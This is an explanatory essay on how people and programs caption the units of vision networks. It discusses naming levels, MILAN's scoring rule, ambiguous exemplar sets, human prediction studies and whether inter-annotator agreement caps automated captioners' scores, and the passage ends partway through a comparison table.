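*Picture Norms for Chinese Preschool Children* compared the most common name that children gave each of 260 pictures with the expected name. For the younger group, the two differed for 88 pictures. The children's name was broader in 46 of these cases, such as "clothes" for a vest, narrower in two, and the name of a part in another two. Preschool children know fewer words than adult workers do, so adult workers may not give broader names as often. They could also name parts more often when a highlight singles out part of an object.

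### Scoring captions with a word hierarchy

"Swans" and "birds" score zero on word overlap, although every swan is a bird. A program could recognise the relation by looking the words up in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Ordonez, Deng and colleagues show one such chain for a whistling swan in *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*: object, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, bird, aquatic bird, swan, whistling swan.

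One common score, Wu–Palmer similarity, compares the depth of two words with the depth of the most specific category that contains both:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

Here $c$ is the shared category. If "object" has depth 1, then "bird" has depth 6 and "swan" has depth 8. Their shared category is "bird" itself, so their similarity is (2 × 6)/(6 + 8), or 0.86.

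The table adds three more pairs, on the assumption that "pelican" sits directly below "aquatic bird", like "swan", and that "feather" sits three steps below "object" on a separate branch. The program compares only the main noun of each caption.

| Captions | Shared category | Wu–Palmer | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "swans" / "birds" | bird | 0.86 | 0 |
| "swans" / "animals" | animal | 0.55 | 0 |
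| "swans" / "pelicans" | aquatic bird | 0.88 | 0 |
| "a swan" / "swan feathers" | object | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Scoring names with the hierarchy gives credit for the broader names "birds" and "animals", but too much credit for "pelicans". If every image shows a swan, the wrong name "pelicans" scores slightly higher than the correct name "birds", because "pelicans" is as specific as "swans" and belongs to the same group. "Swan feathers" scores very low because this measure uses only "is a kind of" links. WordNet also records some parts of things, but a program has to use those links separately.

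A stricter rule would give credit only when one word is above the other on the same branch of the hierarchy. It would accept "birds" for swans and reject "pelicans", but it would also accept "objects", which is true of almost any image and gives very little information about a unit. The exact scores also depend on how many levels the hierarchy has. With three extra levels above "object", "swans" and "animals" would score 0.71 instead of 0.55, even though neither word's meaning has changed.

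Hierarchies are harder to use for whole captions. To place "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" in a hierarchy, a program has to find the main noun and choose the right meaning of "line". It would still miss the radiating arrangement, the most informative part of the caption.

Programs can also learn which name people usually choose. *Learning to name objects* reports that its models produced names significantly closer to human ones than those from a system that could choose labels at different levels of a hierarchy. This works for objects in photographs, where people's preferences are fairly consistent, but captions of units would be a less consistent target.

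### How MILAN chooses a level

MILAN's scoring rule, $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$, penalises common wording, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Suppose people write "birds" 100 times as often as "peacocks" when they caption units in general. Let $b$ be the broader caption and $n$ the narrower one. Rearranging the formula shows that MILAN prefers the narrower caption when

$$\frac{p(n \mid E)}{p(b \mid E)} > \left(\frac{p(n)}{p(b)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

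The ratio on the right depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | "Peacocks" wins if, for these images, it is |
|---|---|
| 0 | more likely than "birds" |
| 0.2 | more than 40% as likely as "birds" |
| 1 | more than 1% as likely as "birds" |

If 10% of people would write "birds" for these images and 5% would write "peacocks", a program with $\lambda = 0$ would return "birds". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the setting that Hernandez and colleagues used, it would return "peacocks".

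Their original definition is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. It penalised common words such as "the", which tended to produce awkward English, so they added $\lambda$ to weaken the penalty. They also chose from only 50 candidate descriptions that were already likely for the images, so a very specific caption that hardly anyone would write may never be considered.

The penalty applies to common wording, which is not quite the same as general meaning. "Old automobiles" is no more specific than "antique cars", but it would gain an advantage if workers used it less often.

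Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN with a version that chose the most likely human caption. MILAN's BERTScore against the human captions was higher on all four networks they tested, by 0.01 to 0.08. One possible reason is that the most common caption can be unlike most captions. If 10% of people write "birds" and the rest are split among many phrases that are more detailed, "birds" is the most likely caption but a poor match for what the other 90% wrote.

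The penalty does not make MILAN's captions consistently more specific than human ones. For one unit, the human caption was "noses" and MILAN's was "Dog noses". For another, the human caption was "fruit, insects, food" and MILAN's was "Food". In tests on units outside its training data, MILAN's captions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for human captions, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with about 4,600.

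MILAN applies the same $\lambda$ to every unit, but human annotators have no equivalent shared standard. The instructions for MILANNOTATIONS gave no guidance on how specific a caption should be, and the qualification test only implied that detail was desirable. Two workers could notice the same peacocks and think of the same captions, yet one could write "birds" and the other "peacocks" because the second valued detail more.

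Clearer instructions might reduce this source of disagreement, but no published study seems to have told annotators of units which level to use and measured the effect. The closest is the 1976 naming experiment, in which Rosch and colleagues varied how specific a name had to be to tell the pictures apart. The students kept using basic-level names, but they were asked only to name the objects, not to distinguish them, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to an explicit instruction about the level.

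## What if the images do not settle what the neuron responds to?

Workers who agreed on how specific a caption should be could still write different captions, because a unit's exemplar set can fit several explanations equally well. Fifteen highlighted regions may share a colour, a material, a shape, an object part and a setting. If these always appear together, nothing in the images shows which of them makes the unit respond. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

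Workers apparently described one AlexNet unit as both "red objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". A lit red and yellow sign fits both captions, but pictures of a red brick wall, which doesn't glow, and a glowing yellow lamp, which isn't red, could show which caption is better. Hernandez and colleagues also printed the captions "metal hooks" and "rusty objects", apparently for the same DINO unit. An old iron hook fits both, but a chrome hook fits only "metal hooks" and a corroded car door fits only "rusty objects".

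Both captions in each of these pairs may be true of the 15 images, but they imply different responses to other images. Neither is a broader version of the other, as "birds" is of "peacocks". The DINO unit's captions could both be too broad, if the unit responds only to rusty hooks.

### How often would a second theme appear by accident?

Suppose a unit responds only to redness, and a share $r$ of the red images in the collection also glow. If the 15 exemplars are independent draws from the red images, the chance that all of them glow is $r^{15}$. A hurried worker might accept a theme that fits only 12 of the 15, and a partial match like that is much more likely to occur by chance than a full one.

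| Share of red images that glow | All 15 glow | At least 12 glow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 2% |
| 80% | 4% | 65% |
| 90% | 21% | 94% |

An accidental theme rarely fits every image unless it nearly always appears with the property the neuron responds to, but it often fits most of the images even when the two appear together less consistently.

Choosing exemplars because they activate a unit most strongly can make the ambiguity worse. If a unit mainly detects hooks but rust adds a little to its response, the top images may nearly all show rusty hooks, even if most hooks in the collection are clean.

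### Choices that change what the annotator sees

The image collection determines which properties appear together. ImageNet has a class for hooks, so a search through it will find many hooks. For the same unit, a collection with few hooks but plenty of old machinery might produce exemplars that seem to share only rust.

To rank images by how strongly a neuron responds, researchers also have to choose how to reduce each activation map to a single number. For example, suppose two images each have a 13 by 13 map. In the first, one position has an activation of 50 and the rest are zero, so the maximum is 50 and the mean is about 0.3. In the second, every position has an activation of 5, so the maximum and the mean are both 5. The first image ranks higher by maximum, and the second ranks higher by mean. An annotator might therefore see small red lights when images are ranked by maximum and large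 red walls when they are ranked by mean.

According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, MILANNOTATIONS ranked images by maximum activation, while the researchers ranked them by mean activation in their own rating experiment. They acknowledge that the maximum would probably have suited MILAN better, and that no choice of images would suit every method. Some of Describe-and-Dissect's lead over MILAN in that experiment could therefore come from the choice of images.

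The activation threshold matters too. MILANNOTATIONS keeps a unit's threshold the same for all images, whereas Describe-and-Dissect calculates a new one for each image with Otsu's method. This method splits the positions into a weak group and a strong group and chooses the split with the largest value of

$$W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

where $W_b$ and $W_f$ are the shares of positions in the weak and strong groups, and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_f$ are their average activations. Suppose 80% of an image has an activation of 1, another 15% has 5, and the last 5% has 9. Splitting between 1 and 5 gives 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 6)², or 4.0. Splitting between 5 and 9 gives about 2.6, so the method selects the strongest 20% of the image. A fixed threshold of 7 would select only 5%. If the picture shows a hook, the larger region might contain all of it and the smaller one only a patch of brown metal.

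A tight highlight can rule out the setting, and sometimes the rest of the object, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the redness and glow of a lamp or the rust and curve of a hook.

### Cropped or whole images?

Describe-and-Dissect gives its captioning model both whole images and crops around the regions where the neuron responds most strongly. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* gives examples where each helped. For one unit, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". For another, the crops were so small that the captioning model tended to describe irrelevant details, and whole images made the theme "canine" more evident. In other examples, cropping removed irrelevant background and improved the caption.

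The researchers present "aquatic" as the better description, which is doubtful. The unit is in the first block of layers of what appears to be a ResNet-50, where a unit's receptive field is only about 35 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. That is enough to detect blue but hardly enough to recognise a sea. "Aquatic" may describe what blue photographs usually show, in which case whole images would have made the caption more informative about the pictures but less accurate about the unit.

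A program wrote the captions in this comparison, and the study reports no counts, so it doesn't show how often people would change their captions. The researchers decided not to highlight regions for their human raters. They note that the highlighting threshold and how the rest of the image was treated would also have affected the ratings.

### Can people predict what will activate a unit?

Researchers can test what people learn from exemplars by asking them to predict a unit's response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had ten people do this for units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. On each trial, participants saw images that activated a unit most and least strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. One photograph came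 from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. Participants learned the right answer after each choice.

With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly 92% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With synthetic images that a program had optimised to activate the unit, accuracy was 82%. Without any reference images, it was close to 50%.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of reference images. Accuracy was 73% when participants saw a single strongly activating photograph and 91% when they saw nine of these and nine minimally activating ones. Three participants said the minimally activating images were important to their decisions. MILANNOTATIONS workers did not see any minimally activating images.

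Experts and lay people did equally well. When the researchers compared easy and difficult units, the easy ones seemed to have clear object parts or shapes. The exemplars of difficult units were varied, matched no familiar concept, or were visually ambiguous, giving conflicting information about which shared property mattered more.

Later studies tested more models and harder questions:

| Study | Networks | Choice between | Accuracy with natural exemplars |
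|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | GoogLeNet | a strongly and a weakly activating photograph | 92% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | GoogLeNet | two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered | about 66% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | nine models | a strongly and a weakly activating photograph | about 80% |

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers, with 30 workers for each unit. Larger and newer models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet. The workers were less accurate than those in the first study, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different participants and selected units differently. Accuracy also fell sharply when the new photographs had less extreme activations.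 People may therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without knowing much about how it responds to more ordinary ones.

In the experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of an image a unit's activation depends on. As they describe in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, they made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine exemplars and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

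With no exemplars, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering a prominent object would matter. Exemplars raised this to only 66–67%. Accuracy was in the same range when the researchers blurred everything in each exemplar except its most important patch, so highlighting the right place didn't noticeably help people work out what the unit responded to.

The patches had a drawback for testing colour, because each square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. A square over a red car would be reddish, so it would hide the car's shape but could leave much of its colour visible.

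### Can people describe groups that a machine has found?

Predicting which images belong together and putting the reason into words are separate abilities. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured both in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, using groups of images found by SeLa and MoCo, two methods that learn from photographs without labels. Although these groups were not exemplar sets of units, people faced a similar problem because nobody had defined the groups' themes in advance.

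Mechanical Turk workers saw ten images from a group and chose which of two new images also belonged to it. The incorrect image came from either a random group or the most similar group. In a separate test, workers saw a short written description instead of the ten images. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for groups that match a single ImageNet label poorly, moderately or well, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

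| Method and match to one label | Ten images, random alternative | Ten images, similar alternative | Description written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

Groups with a moderate match were nearly as easy to recognise as the purest ones, so a group can make sense to people even if it doesn't match an existing label. Descriptions also worked well for most groups. For the poorly matching SeLa groups, a description was more useful than ten images. Laina and colleagues give the example of a group described as "low quality photo". Ten blurry pictures of different things also have subjects, colours and settings, and the description lets the viewer ignore these.

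For the poorly matching MoCo groups, the images were more useful than the description, because people could recognise something in them that the description had missed or only partly covered.

With a similar alternative, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, and workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.52, compared with 0.33 to 1.00 when the alternative was random. Ambiguity may not be the only cause. Each method divided the photographs into 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet labels, so some neighbouring groups may not differ in any way people could notice.

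The high scores for descriptions apparently come from the easier test with random alternatives, which a vague description can pass. SeLa put portraits of snow leopards and pictures of their whole bodies in different groups. The description "snow leopards" would help a worker reject a picture of a teapot, but it wouldn't separate the two groups. The study also measured how useful a description was, not whether two people would have written the same one.

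### Why good predictions don't lead to matching captions

Someone can predict a unit's response with the wrong theme in mind, provided that this theme usually appears along with the right one. Let $a$ be the share of strongly activating test images that show the theme, and $b$ the share of weakly activating ones that do. A participant picks the image with the theme, and guesses if both images show it or neither does. If the two images are drawn independently, the chance of a correct answer is

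$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

Suppose a unit responds only to redness. If 90% of its strongly activating images also glow, and 10% of its weakly activating images do, a participant who looks only for glowing things will be right 90% of the time, close to the 92% in the first experiment. One who looks for redness would do slightly better, and the two would make the same choice on most trials. If both had to write a caption, the first might write "bright glowing areas" and the second "red objects".

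People may also predict well without a caption in mind, by picking the image that looks more like the exemplars. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image and could not explain how. Four participants said their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable than further thought. A person who matches images this way still has to choose a property to mention when asked for a caption, and two people might choose differently.

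High accuracy in these experiments is therefore compatible with low agreement between captions. It shows that the exemplars contain useful information about the unit, but not that people have identified the property that drives it.

### Images that could separate rival captions

To choose between "metal hooks" and "rusty objects", a researcher needs images in which hooks and rust appear separately. In this invented example, the numbers are the unit's activations:

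| | Hook | Flat sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Rusty | 10 | 2 |
| Clean | 9 | 1 |

Hooks average 9.5 and sheets 1.5, a difference of 8. Rusty things average 6 and clean things 5, a difference of 1. "Metal hooks" is therefore the better caption, although testing whether "metal" belongs in it would require a plastic hook. If only the rusty hook had activated the unit, both captions would have been too broad. Testing every combination soon becomes laborious, because five properties that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations.

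Researchers can search an existing collection for images that resemble a unit's exemplars but activate it only weakly. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* describes a captioning program, FALCON, that does this. If a picture of a rusty sheet activated the unit only weakly, that would count against the caption "rusty objects". The search can find only images that are in the collection, and a similar image may differ from the exemplars in several ways, so it may be unclear which difference lowered the activation.

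Editing gives more control, because a researcher can recolour a hook without changing its shape or background. But an edit can introduce something the unit responds to, such as the sharp edges of a pasted patch. Describe-and-Dissect instead generates new pictures from its candidate captions.

Annotators could see such images before they write. A worker who saw a clean hook among the strongly activating images and a rusty sheet among the weakly activating ones would have a reason to write "hooks" rather than "rust". The least activating images in the collection would rarely help as much. If they showed lawns, for example, both captions would still fit, because the images would contain neither hooks nor rust.

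## Does human disagreement set an upper limit for automated captions?

Low agreement between annotators seems to limit how well an automated captioner can score. If one annotator writes "metal hooks" and another writes "rusty objects", no caption can match both exactly, so the best possible score against the two, called the agreement ceiling, is below 1.

Many researchers assume that a program's captions can't agree with a person's more than another person's do. They reason that two workers who see the same images and follow the same instructions differ only through chance and personal habit, neither of which a program can predict from the images. If they are right, a program that scores 0.21 on the ImageNet ResNet152 can't score higher, because 0.21 is the average agreement between people on that network.

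Human disagreement keeps the best possible score below 1, but programs can still score above the level of human agreement. MILAN did so on all seven networks in MILANNOTATIONS.

### Scores above human agreement

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks, each time training it only on captions from the other networks. They did the same for a version that returned the most likely human caption. The table gives BERTScores for both versions, for the one-word labels from Network Dissection, and for human agreement on the same networks.

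| Network | Agreement between people | MILAN | Most likely caption | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

MILAN's scores exceed human agreement by 0.10 to 0.14, but at least part of this gap probably comes from how the scoring works, rather than from MILAN describing units better than people do. Network Dissection, in the last column, also scores above human agreement on both versions of ResNet152, although it picks one-word labels from a fixed list and wasn't trained on the workers' captions. Those labels are unlikely to describe units better than people's phrases do.

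MILAN did even better, scoring between 0.28 and 0.52, when Hernandez and colleagues trained it on 90% of a network's units and tested it on the other 10%. The highest score was for the BigGAN trained on Places365, where people agree at only 0.24. Training on the same network probably helped MILAN learn the words that workers tended to use for that network's units.

Later captioners scored slightly higher. *DeViL* compares its own program with MILAN and with ClipCap, which captions ordinary photographs by passing image features to a ready-made language model. The comparison covers 13 tests, which differ in whether the program had trained on units from the test network. The last two columns are averages of the individual scores.

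| Program | All 13 tests | Six tests on familiar networks | Seven tests on new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.362 | 0.417 | 0.316 |
| ClipCap | 0.381 | 0.437 | 0.333 |
| DeViL | 0.382 | 0.442 | 0.331 |

The overall averages mix easy and hard tests, so they aren't directly comparable with MILAN's four scores above. But even the averages for new networks exceed 0.27, the highest human agreement for any network.

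Other measures don't support the idea that the three programs scored so similarly because they were all close to a ceiling. DeViL beat ClipCap by 33.7 to 25.1 on CIDEr and by 6.28 to 3.99 on BLEU, so the captions still had room to improve in ways that hardly changed the BERTScore.

### How a program can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a lizard. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that is always right agrees with each annotator 80% of the time, more often than the annotators agree with each other, because only one of the two can make a mistake.

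The gap is wider if the reference is the majority answer of three such annotators. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The perfect program therefore agrees with the majority 89.6% of the time, while a fourth annotator would agree only 73.8%.

A program can have this advantage even when the questions have no correct answer. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who answered partly at random. Each item had a value $x$, and an annotator said yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If this probability is 70% for some item, the annotators give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a program that always says yes agrees with each of them 70% of the time. For any probability $p$,

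$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \le \max(p,\,1-p)$$

so the program does at least as well by always giving the more likely answer. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 such items and tested it on 100 more. Averaged over 100 repetitions, its F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

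The researchers then varied the simulation in 54 ways. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the model in only eight of them. In seven, the researchers had made the model answer partly at random too. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and relied on a cue that the model couldn't detect. Something similar could happen with captions if workers noticed that lines radiate from a centre but the program could detect only the lines.

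When the simulated annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, the model's lead grew because it learned a compromise between them. A captioner might likewise do better by writing "birds" for a unit that some workers call "animals" and others call "peacocks". The researchers chose the settings so that the model would sometimes win and sometimes lose, so its record of 46 wins out of 54 is weak evidence of how often programs exceed human agreement in practice.

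Real programs have also scored above human agreement. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim, in language processing research, that human agreement limits how well programs can score. They quote six papers that make the claim, none of which cites a source. Starting from about 100 papers, they and a literature search service found six that reported a total of 20 programs scoring above human agreement. The median score of these programs was 0.84, and the median human agreement was 0.75.

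Boguslav and Cohen selected these papers because the programs had exceeded human agreement, so the count doesn't show how common this is. They also compared figures that aren't always on the same scale. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance, and program performance as F1, which doesn't. The two are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark names in a long text, but not for yes-or-no questions. If half the answers in the 80% example were yes, the same two annotators would have an F1 of 0.68 and a kappa of 0.36. Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure for people and programs.

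Human agreement can predict a program's score without limiting it. Across all the programs Boguslav and Cohen examined, including those that scored below human agreement, the rank correlation between human agreement and program score was 0.51. Tasks that people answer consistently are often easier for programs too. MILAN's four scores are all higher than human agreement on those networks, but they follow nearly the same order.

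Captions of photographs and videos show the same pattern. Chan and colleagues found that captions from leading models scored higher than held-out human captions on automatic measures. They attributed the higher scores to the variety in people's wording, not to better captions from the models.

Treating human agreement as a ceiling can cause practical problems. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity. Its creators collected new ratings partly because programs had matched the level of human agreement on older datasets, and they took this to mean that those datasets could no longer guide improvement.

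### What could explain MILAN's lead?

MILAN may have had an advantage simply because each unit has three reference captions. Hernandez and colleagues don't specify how they combined the three scores. If they kept only the closest match for MILAN, as the BERTScore package by Zhang and colleagues does, but averaged the scores of all pairs of human captions, then MILAN's score and the human score aren't comparable.

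An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program writes captions exactly as people do, and its similarity to any one human caption is 0.5 with a probability of 42% and otherwise 0. The average is then 0.21, the level of human agreement on the ImageNet ResNet152. If the three similarities vary independently, the closest of the three captions gives an average of

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.58^3) \approx 0.40$$

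which is higher than MILAN's 0.35. Using the closest match for people too would not remove the whole difference, because each worker's caption has only two others to match. Their average would be 0.33. In real data the advantage would probably be smaller, because an ambiguous unit tends to lower all three similarities together.

Even with identical scoring, a program could raise its score by writing only what several workers' captions have in common. For example, the table shows each worker's average word-overlap F1 with the other two for the three captions about animal legs, and the average F1 of an invented caption with all three.

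| Caption | Written by | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "the legs of animals" | worker | 0.56 |
| "legs of birds and animals" | worker | 0.53 |
| "upper portion of animal legs" | worker | 0.42 |
| "legs of animals" | invented | 0.70 |

The invented caption adds no information to the workers' captions, and it omits the birds and the upper part of the legs. It scores well because each of its words appears in at least two of the workers' captions. In an extreme case, a program could give every unit the same vague phrase and still match part of what people wrote.

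MILAN's captions are short, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5 for people. Hernandez and colleagues think that long formulas partly explain the very low scores of Compositional Explanations. But it isn't clear that short captions raised MILAN's scores. Across the 13 tests, the average length of its captions had almost no correlation with its BERTScore (about −0.09). Its best result, on the Places365 BigGAN, came with fairly long captions of 3.8 words. This comparison is crude because the networks also differ in how hard they are to caption. A direct test would be to shorten the human captions to about three words and score them again.

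A program can therefore exceed human agreement without describing units better than people do. MILAN's captions are shorter, but it is still unknown how much of its lead comes from the scoring rule, from wording that several workers share, or from accurate captions.

### The ceiling for numerical ratings

If annotators give numerical ratings instead of captions, the ceiling has a simple formula. Suppose they rate how clearly each of many images shows a concept. Let annotator $j$'s rating be $X_j = T + E_j$, where $T$ is the part that all annotators share and $E_j$ is that annotator's own random error. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to $T$ and to each other, and that they vary by the same amount for every annotator. The correlation between two annotators is then

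$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

This value is the reliability of one annotator's ratings. A program that predicts $T$ perfectly has the following correlation with one annotator:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(T, X_j) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

The square root is larger than $r$ whenever $r$ is between 0 and 1, so the program can again agree with people more than they agree with each other. Averaging several annotators removes some of the error and raises the limit further. The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the average of three annotators.

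| Correlation between two annotators | Ceiling against one annotator | Ceiling against the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Neuroscientists call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. A brain cell doesn't respond the same way each time an animal sees the same picture, and a model that works only from the picture can't predict the variation. Researchers therefore show each picture repeatedly, use the reliability of the responses to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, and judge models against that ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.50, a model with a correlation of 0.40 has reached 80% of it.

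The same formula doesn't apply to captions. It needs a correlation between two sets of ratings, but BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts, and its zero point depends on random web sentences. Captions also can't be split into a shared part and an error that add up to the whole. So although the square root of 0.21 is 0.46, we can't conclude that MILAN's 0.35 on the ImageNet ResNet152 is about three quarters of the way to the ceiling. The formula could give a ceiling for the ticking task in *Beyond Top Activations*, but only roughly, because the errors in yes-or-no answers depend on the correct answer.

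### Holding out one annotator

A fair comparison would treat a human caption exactly like a program's caption. Anyone could make this comparison with the captions that Hernandez and colleagues published:

1. Set aside one of a unit's three human captions and score it against the other two.
2. Score the program's caption against the same two captions, using the same rule for combining them.
3. Repeat this with each of the three captions set aside in turn.
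4. Average the results over all units in a network that the program did not train on.

The human score is a baseline for automated captions, not an upper limit. It is the score a typical worker would get if evaluated as a captioning program. A program could score higher without being more accurate.

Researchers could estimate the ceiling by searching for the phrase that is most similar, on average, to a unit's reference captions. For the animal-legs unit, no phrase can average more than about 0.70 in word overlap, compared with 0.50 between the workers. The ceiling is therefore well above human agreement but well below 1. The 0.70 is too high as an estimate for future captions, because the phrase was chosen to fit these three. With more captions per unit, researchers could choose the phrase using half of them and score it against the other half. That estimate would be more cautious, since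 the search might miss a better phrase.

The yes-or-no example shows why the estimates differ. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer agrees with each of them 84% of the time on average, and no other set of answers can score higher on the same data. A program that always gave the correct answer would agree with each annotator only 80% of the time, because the majority is sometimes wrong. Two annotators agree with each other 68% of the time, so the perfect program's score falls between the human baseline and the highest possible score.

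Boguslav and Cohen mention two other options. One is to measure agreement between an annotator and an adjudicator, who reviews the annotators' answers and makes the final decision. The other is to estimate the quality of each label with a statistical model. An adjudicator could reject careless captions but would still have to choose between "birds" and "peacocks", so the ceiling would depend partly on the adjudicator's preferred level of detail.

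### Agreement with people and accuracy about the unit

All of these upper limits apply to how well a program can match human captions, not how accurately it can describe a unit. The difference matters most when annotators make the same mistake.

Suppose all annotators give the same wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares three possible sources of new answers.

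| Source of answers | Accuracy | Agreement with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 81% | 83.8% |
| A program that is always right | 100% | 81% |
| A program that makes only the shared mistakes | 90% | 91% |

The perfect program agrees least with the annotators, and the program that has learned their shared mistakes agrees most. Adding more annotators wouldn't help, because the majority would still be wrong about the same questions.

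The three workers who captioned each unit in MILANNOTATIONS could easily make the same mistake, because they all saw the same 15 images. If every image showed a rusty hook and the unit responded only to hooks, all three might write "rusty objects". A captioner trained on many such captions could learn to make the same mistake and would score well, while an accurate captioner that wrote "hooks" would score badly.

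Low agreement among people doesn't rule out accurate answers from a program. One of the studies that Boguslav and Cohen collected tested whether people and programs could detect lies in recordings from trials. People did only slightly better than chance, and their agreement was low, with kappa values between 0.01 and 0.20. A program did much better, which was possible because it didn't have to rely on people's guesses to learn who was lying.

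Hernandez and colleagues describe their comparison with human captions as mainly a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful. They also tested MILAN's captions without relying on human references. They trained a ResNet18 on images from ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. The network's accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but 58.8% on test images with a randomly chosen, usually wrong class name in the corner.

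The researchers then searched MILAN's captions for the words "text", "word" or "letter" and found matches for 300 of the 1,024 units. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they chose units without using the captions, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary images, accuracy rose by less than one point. They used the misleading images to decide how many units to remove, and when they didn't, the gain fell to 3.1 points.

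This supports the claim that at least some of the units respond to text, however much people would disagree about their captions. But the experiment tests only this broad category. It can't show whether the finer details of MILAN's captions are right, because removing the units would have had the same effect whether MILAN had captioned them "text" or "white letters on dark signs".

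## Can captions that disagree still rank automated methods?

Disagreement between annotators lowers every program's score, but it doesn't necessarily change the programs' ranking. If differences in wording lower each score by about the same amount, the best program would still come first, given enough units. But when researchers compared three programs on MILANNOTATIONS, the ranking depended on the similarity measure, and labelling every unit "depictions" beat all three programs on average.

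### One word against three programs

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports this test in an appendix. It compares the human captions of the 103 selected ResNet152 units with those from three automated methods: Describe-and-Dissect, a version of MILAN trained on Places365, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to pick a label from a fixed list. The last column shows how similar the human captions were to each other.

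| Measure | Layer | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, CLIP | 1 | 0.744 | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| | 2 | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| | 3 | 0.789 | 0.741 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| | 4 | 0.774 | 0.729 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| | All | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Cosine, mpnet | 1 | 0.080 | 0.196 | 0.095 | 0.249 | 0.112 |
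| | 2 | 0.114 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.251 | 0.117 |
| | 3 | 0.146 | 0.204 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.128 |
| | 4 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
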